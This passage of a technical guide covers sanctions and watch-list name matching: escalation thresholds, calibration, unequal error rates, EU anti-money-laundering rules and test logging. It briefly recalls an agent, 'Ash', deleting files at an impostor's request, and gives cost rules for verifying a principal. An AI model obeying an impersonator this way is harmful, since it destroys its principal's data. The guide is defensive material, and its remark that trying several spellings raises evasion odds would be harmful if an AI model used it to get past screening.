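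People also adapt to the check. Finanstilsynet assumes that listed persons change, reorder, omit or obscure parts of their listed details. Its altered names imitate this behaviour, but software chose the alterations without knowing which ones would pass. A miss rate per case does not capture the advantage of being able to try several times. If each new spelling had an independent 7% chance of getting through, a person who tried ten would have about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts are difficult at a bank that inspects passports, but much easier with an online service that asks only for a name and an e-mail address.

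Sanctioned people can also choose where to apply, and someone who knew which system found 5% of altered names would choose the bank that used it. Sweden's weighted average applies to a person whose chance of choosing a bank is proportional to the bank's size.

Operators can narrow these gaps by turning each real miss into a new type of test case. After the Halifax case, for example, a bank could plant records for other people on the list, with their names spelled as they would be in their passports. The FCA recommends testing again after material changes to the list or the system, and rerunning the tests based on past misses would show whether an update had brought back an old fault.

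## Setting thresholds and handling uncertain matches

An operator can use a planted test to learn how many matches its check misses at one threshold. To choose the threshold, the operator also has to decide how serious each kind of error would be.

Suppose p is the probability that a customer is the party on a deny list. If the operator clears the customer, the expected cost is p times the cost of a miss. If it escalates the case, meaning that it sends the case to a person, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a wasted review. It should escalate whenever

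p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a review,

which is the same as p > review / (miss + review). If a miss costs $1,000,000 and a review $50, the operator should escalate any case with p above about 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

The Zaytsev pair had odds of about 1 in 650 of being a match. Clearing it without review would have an expected cost of about $1,500, so a $50 review is worthwhile. The bank in that example dismissed pairs with odds worse than 1 in 100, which makes sense only if a miss costs at most about 100 times as much as a review.

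A needless review also harms the wrongly stopped customer through delay or a lost sale. If that harm is worth $500, the full cost of a needless review is $550 and the threshold rises to about 1 in 1,800. The Zaytsev pair would still go to a reviewer, but many weaker matches would not.

### The reverse rule for a principal

When an agent decides whether to accept somebody as its principal, the costly error is a false match. It should grant a request only if

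p × cost of refusing the real principal > (1 − p) × cost of obeying a stranger,

or p > stranger / (stranger + refusal). The threshold depends on what the person is asking for, as these illustrative costs show:

| Request | Cost of obeying a stranger | Cost of refusing the principal | Grant if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the office opening hours | $1 | $5 | 17% |
| Draft a reply for later approval | $20 | $20 | 50% |
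| Pay $10,000 | $10,000 | $50 | 99.5% |
| Delete all the company's records | $1,000,000 | $50 | 99.995% |

A familiar display name and a plausible tone may be enough for the first two requests, but the last two need an identifier that a stranger could not copy.

The agent can also ask for proof of identity. Suppose asking costs $2 in lost time and always settles who the person is. For the $10,000 payment, the agent should pay without asking only if p is above 99.98%, and refuse without asking only if p is below 4%. Between those values, it should ask. The middle band in Fellegi and Sunter's two-threshold model has the same purpose, but here the costs determine its limits.

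### Scores that are not probabilities

Both rules need calibrated probabilities, not similarity scores. OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher gave the two Khalid Mehmoods a score of 0.98, which, if read as a probability, would mean odds of 49 to 1 that they were the same man. At its threshold of 0.15, the matcher also flagged about 62% of the non-matching pairs in the test by Smith and colleagues.

A score that is calibrated on one set of pairs can be badly wrong on another. About 77% of the OpenSanctions pairs are true matches, compared with 2% of the alerts in the earlier example of a company with 50 listed customers. A pattern of evidence that means a 50% chance of a match in the first set means only about 0.6% in the second, even if the pattern's frequency among true matches and its frequency among non-matches are the same in both sets. The operator has to adjust the odds for the share of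 true matches among the pairs it will score.

A threshold of 1 in 20,000 is also hard to check. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to examine 60,000 random pairs from just below it and find no true match to support the claim that clearing such pairs is safe. An operator that can't do this is better off with a policy like Huyut's, which allows a clearance only on clear evidence. The cost calculation still helps show how strong that evidence has to be.

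### What to do when a match is uncertain

An operator with an uncertain match has five main options, and each works differently for the three roles:

| Response | Principal | Counterparty | Protected party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a stronger identifier | Login or signature from a registered key | Passport or company number | Patient or case number from whoever requests the file |
| Confirm through a known channel | Message to the owner's recorded account | Call to a number already on file | Contact through the person's own record, if that is safe |
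| Limit the action to what can be undone | Draft without sending | Hold the payment | Withhold the information for now |
| Pass the case to a person | The company's administrator | A sanctions investigator | Staff who may see the record |
| Refuse | Any privileged action without proof | Service to a customer who won't identify themselves | Any disclosure while doubt remains |

Asking for more information helps only if the answer can separate the candidates. Yufei He, Ruoyu Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time*, which presents ARIA, an agent that learns from human experts. A Malaysian customer named Siti Aishah binti Hamid, born on 12 May 1985, resembles a watch-list entry for Aishah Hamid, also known as Siti Hamid, born in May 1985. ARIA classes the pair as a potential match because "binti Hamid" means "daughter of Hamid" and the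 shorter name could be an abbreviation.

The customer has already given her full birth date, but the list gives only a month and year, so a second document confirming her birthday would add nothing to the match score. Under the earlier assumption that strangers are born within the same 30-year span, a shared month and year adds about 8.4 bits to the score, while a shared full date adds 13.2. An investigator would do better to find out what office the listed woman holds and whether the customer has ever held it.

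For a principal, a known channel is one that the agent had on record before the request arrived. If Ash had written to the real Chris's recorded Discord account before deleting its files, the impostor would not have received the question. Asking "Is this really you?" in the impostor's channel does not verify the sender's identity. An agent should also distrust a telephone number changed the day before the request.

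Customers can usually provide documents to help settle an uncertain match. An operator that asks for a passport number should link any later application from that customer to the earlier one. Otherwise, a barred customer can keep reapplying with different spellings of their name until the operator no longer asks for identification. A bank can let a new customer open an account but hold all payments until it has settled the match. Each hold needs a deadline and a named person responsible for it, because an indefinite hold in practice refuses the customer without anyone having decided to.

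The protected party is usually absent, and the user who wants the information can't be relied on to say whether it is confidential. Asking the user could also reveal that the clinic has a patient called Anna Berg. The agent should withhold the file and refer the case to someone authorised to see her record, because staff can release the file later but can't recall it once it has been sent.

### Dividing the work between rules and models

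Ordinary code is better suited than a language model to comparing two birth dates. In Huyut's test, the language models described the relationship between the dates correctly in 98.3% to 98.5% of alerts. A correctly written program would make no such errors, and an error at this step can let a listed person through. A model is the better choice for judging whether two surnames are spellings of the same name.

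A sensible division, close to Huyut's untested proposal, would be:

1. Code compares dates and identifiers and labels each comparison a match, a minor discrepancy, a conflict or missing.
2. The model sees the names and labels them the same, a variant or different.
3. Code applies the written policy to those labels and produces the decision.

If the model also proposes a decision, the program should compare that decision with the result of the third step and escalate any disagreement. This check would have caught most of Qwen's misses in that test. Huyut would allow clearance based on the name alone only if the model is confident and the name is not a near-transliteration.

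The program also needs a safe default for replies it can't read. In Huyut's pilot, only 59.3% of replies from the model glm-5.3 contained a readable decision, because its hidden reasoning had used up the space for the answer. Huyut counted unreadable replies as escalations and dropped that model. A program that treated unreadable replies as "no match" would have cleared about 40% of that model's alerts without any decision.

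Birth dates on a watch list can be wrong, so code should clear a customer only if their birth date conflicts with every listed date. This rule would not have cleared Tamerlan Tsarnaev, because one of the two wrong dates in his watch-list record was too close to his real one to count as a conflict.

### Reviewing the cases that the system cleared

Many operators review alerts but not cleared cases. Reviewing alerts shows how many are false, but it doesn't reveal listed parties whom the system wrongly cleared. Huyut therefore concludes that human reviewers should draw their samples from the cleared cases.

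A small random sample of cleared cases is unlikely to include a wrongly cleared customer. Suppose the company with 2,000 alerts, 40 of them true, uses a model that wrongly clears 2% of the true ones. The model would wrongly clear about one listed customer in each round, among roughly 1,960 cleared cases. A random sample of 200 would have about a 10% chance of including that customer. If the model cleared 400 of the cases on the name alone, and code handled the dates without error, the mistake would almost certainly be among those 400. Drawing the 200 from that group would raise the chance to 50% without adding any cases to review.

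Reviewers should judge the original records before they see the model's decision or its explanation. An explanation can be correct even when the decision is wrong, as Qwen's explanations often were. The operator should also sample pairs that scored just below the alert threshold, because no model or person has examined them.

### The case against simply lowering the threshold

Even if a miss costs 20,000 times as much as a review, lowering the threshold until hardly anyone can slip through may lead to more misses, because reviewers may become less careful as they receive more alerts. Suppose the company's reviewers confirm 98% of the 40 true matches among 2,000 alerts, which is about 39. A lower threshold produces 10,000 alerts with 46 true matches, but the same staff now hurry and confirm only 80%, which is about 37. The company stops about two fewer listed customers, even though the search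 finds six more.

The extra alerts also affect customers unequally. People with common names will match more list entries by chance, and so will people whose names become less distinct when transliterated, as when several Chinese surnames share one Latin spelling. These people may face the same question at every bank.

Sergio Ramirez was one of the people harmed in this way. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), he tried to buy a Nissan in Dublin, California, in February 2011. The dealer ordered a TransUnion credit report, which carried an alert that his name matched one on the US Treasury's sanctions list. A salesman told him he was on a "terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car. His wife bought it in her own name, and he cancelled a trip to Mexico.

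TransUnion compared only first and last names. When Ramirez asked for his file, the company sent a copy that left out the alert, and people who are wrongly flagged can't complain about an alert they haven't seen. The company notified him of the possible match in a separate letter but, according to Justice Thomas's dissent, didn't include instructions for disputing it.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses during the period in question could seek damages in federal court for TransUnion's matching procedures. It found that the other 6,332 had not shown a concrete harm, because their alerts had stayed in the company's files. The ruling decided who could sue, and the majority had no doubt that the alerts were misleading.

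Thomas describes how TransUnion, after losing an earlier lawsuit, stopped flagging similar names and required an exact match on both first and last names. It still did not compare birth dates. The stricter rule continued to flag innocent people, and a listed person could have avoided it by changing one letter, so the case is not an example of a threshold set too low.

For most customers, adding a birth date is far more useful than any change to the name threshold. If one random pair in a million is a match, the field weights used for the Zaytsev pair give odds of a match of only about 1 in 12 when given name and surname agree exactly. A matching birth date would raise those odds to about 780 to 1, and a conflicting one would lower them to about 1 in 240.

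The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) described name-only matching as inadequate in *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), but withdrew that opinion on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The law that Ramirez relied on does not depend on the opinion. It requires reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy" in credit reports.

### How unequal are the errors?

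*A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025), a study outside sanctions screening, linked US graduates to authors in a publication database. For graduates whose names software classified as East Asian, only about 6% of the candidate links based on names were correct, so a reviewer would have seen nearly 16 wrong candidates for each right one. The paper attributes this to how common and similar such names are. The figure describes the candidates before a matcher used other evidence, so it shows the burden of name-only matching, not the final error rate.

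A stricter threshold reduces the number of false alerts but can make them more unequal. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) tested this on census data by raising an alert when enough of a person's recorded attributes matched. The attributes did not include names. The table compares the groups with the most and fewest chance matches:

| Matching attributes required | False alerts, Asian-Pacific Islander men | False alerts, Black women | Ratio |
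|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.6% | 16.9% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 34.3% | 2.2% | 15.5 |
| 7 | 7.7% | 0.1% | 107.1 |

An operator needs to report the false-alert rate for each group as well as the ratio. An operator that looked only at the ratio might choose the loosest threshold as the fairest, which would raise false alerts among Asian-Pacific Islander men from about 8% to 70%.

Language models can also miss more matches for some groups. When Gopal and colleagues asked in Marathi whether two names belonged to the same person, Mistral-Small-24B recognised 40.1% of true matches in Latin letters but only 14.3% in Devanagari. Sarvam-M, a model of similar size adapted to Indian languages, had a much smaller gap (82.0% and 75.2%), but it wrongly accepted about 34% of different-person pairs in Devanagari, compared with under 1% for Mistral. If the models checked Devanagari names against an allow list, Mistral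 would lock out more authorised users, while Sarvam-M would let in more people who aren't on it.

### Better evidence, and where it runs out

An operator can keep a low threshold and use other evidence to rule out the namesakes it flags. It can ask every customer for a full birth date and the original spelling of their name, and calibrate scores separately for each script. It can also record that a customer is not a particular listed person, so that the same alert does not stop the customer every month. That record should identify the customer by account number and identity document, because a clearance stored under a name would also clear the listed person.

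*Reducing Biases in Record Matching Through Scores Calibration* (2024) found that a matcher can look fair at one threshold even though its scores are distributed differently for different groups. A gap between groups may then appear when the operator moves the threshold, so measuring errors at several thresholds can help reveal it. The paper proposes adjusting the scores so that the groups have similar distributions, which does not require retraining the matcher.

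None of this can make every error rate equal. If b is the share of a group that is truly listed, then among its unlisted members

false-alert rate = recall × b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the problem with two simulated groups, one with 50% true cases and the other with 30%. If recall and precision are both 80% in each group, the formula gives false-alert rates of 20% for the first and about 9% for the second. Perfectly calibrated scores would not remove the conflict. Real deny lists contain far smaller shares of any group, but those shares still differ because governments sanction people from some countries much more often than people from others.

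Separate thresholds for each group can equalise one error rate, but two customers in different groups with the same probability of being listed would be treated differently. The operator would also need to know each customer's group, and guessing ethnicity from a name adds another source of error. It is safer to group records by something the operator can see, such as the script of the original name.

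If a list entry contains only a common name, asking every customer for a birth date won't rule anyone out, because the entry has no birth date to compare it with. The operator then has to choose between inconveniencing many people who share the name and accepting a higher risk of missing the listed person. It should at least keep the inconvenience brief and tell people how to resolve it.

### Human intervention under EU law

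From 10 July 2027, the European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation will limit how banks and other "obliged entities" automate these decisions. Two categories of obliged entity have until July 2029. Article 76(5) allows decisions that result from automated processes or AI systems on three conditions:

- The system uses only data that the firm obtained through its customer checks under the regulation.
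- Decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to change how closely the firm checks a customer are subject to "meaningful human intervention".
- The customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a report of suspicious activity.

The second condition covers accepting a customer as well as refusing one. Huyut notes that if clearing an alert counts as such a decision, a model that sends fewer alerts to people also reduces human intervention in the cases it clears. The article does not define "meaningful", so firms can't yet be sure whether sampling cleared cases will be enough. A reviewer who sees only the model's recommendation, or can't change it, probably wouldn't count as intervening meaningfully.

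The regulation also restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin. A firm must tell customers that it may process such data, take the data from reliable sources and keep them accurate. It must not use the data to make biased or discriminatory decisions. A firm that guessed ethnicity from names to set separate thresholds would struggle to meet those conditions.

An AI provider that checks its own users is not normally an obliged entity, so these duties would not apply to it directly. But the explanation and the right to challenge the decision would have helped the Claude users who reported losing their accounts after showing a Chinese passport.

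### What to log and when to test again

To explain a decision or find the cause of a miss, an operator needs to be able to reconstruct what the system compared. For each case it should log:

- both records as they stood at the time, and the version of the list;
- the versions of the matching software, model and prompt;
- the score, the threshold and the finding for each field;
- the decision, who or what made it, and the reason;
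- any question to the customer, the answer, and any later correction.

Operators should keep some pairs that scored below the threshold so that reviewers can sample them. Smith and colleagues describe how OpenSanctions records each analyst's judgement in an audit log and lets analysts revisit it when new evidence arrives. Operators should log and revisit clearances in the same way, because a birth date or alias added to a list later may change the answer.

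Such logs are sensitive, especially when they record who is on a protection list. The EU regulation requires firms to keep customer-check documents for five years after the relationship ends or they refuse the customer, and generally to delete the personal data after that.

Each kind of change calls for a different test:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model, prompt or matching software | The whole process, with the same planted cases as before |
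| New threshold | Missed and false matches for each name type |
| New list or list format | Whether every entry loads, including its aliases and dates |
| Customers from a new country | Calibration, and recall for the spellings they use |
| A confirmed miss | Similar planted cases, and earlier clearances with the same reason |

A hosted model can also change without any action by the operator, a risk Huyut notes for his own results. Running the same few hundred cases every week with fixed settings would help detect this. If several decisions change although the operator's own system has not, the operator should have people review that model's clearances until it has repeated the full test.
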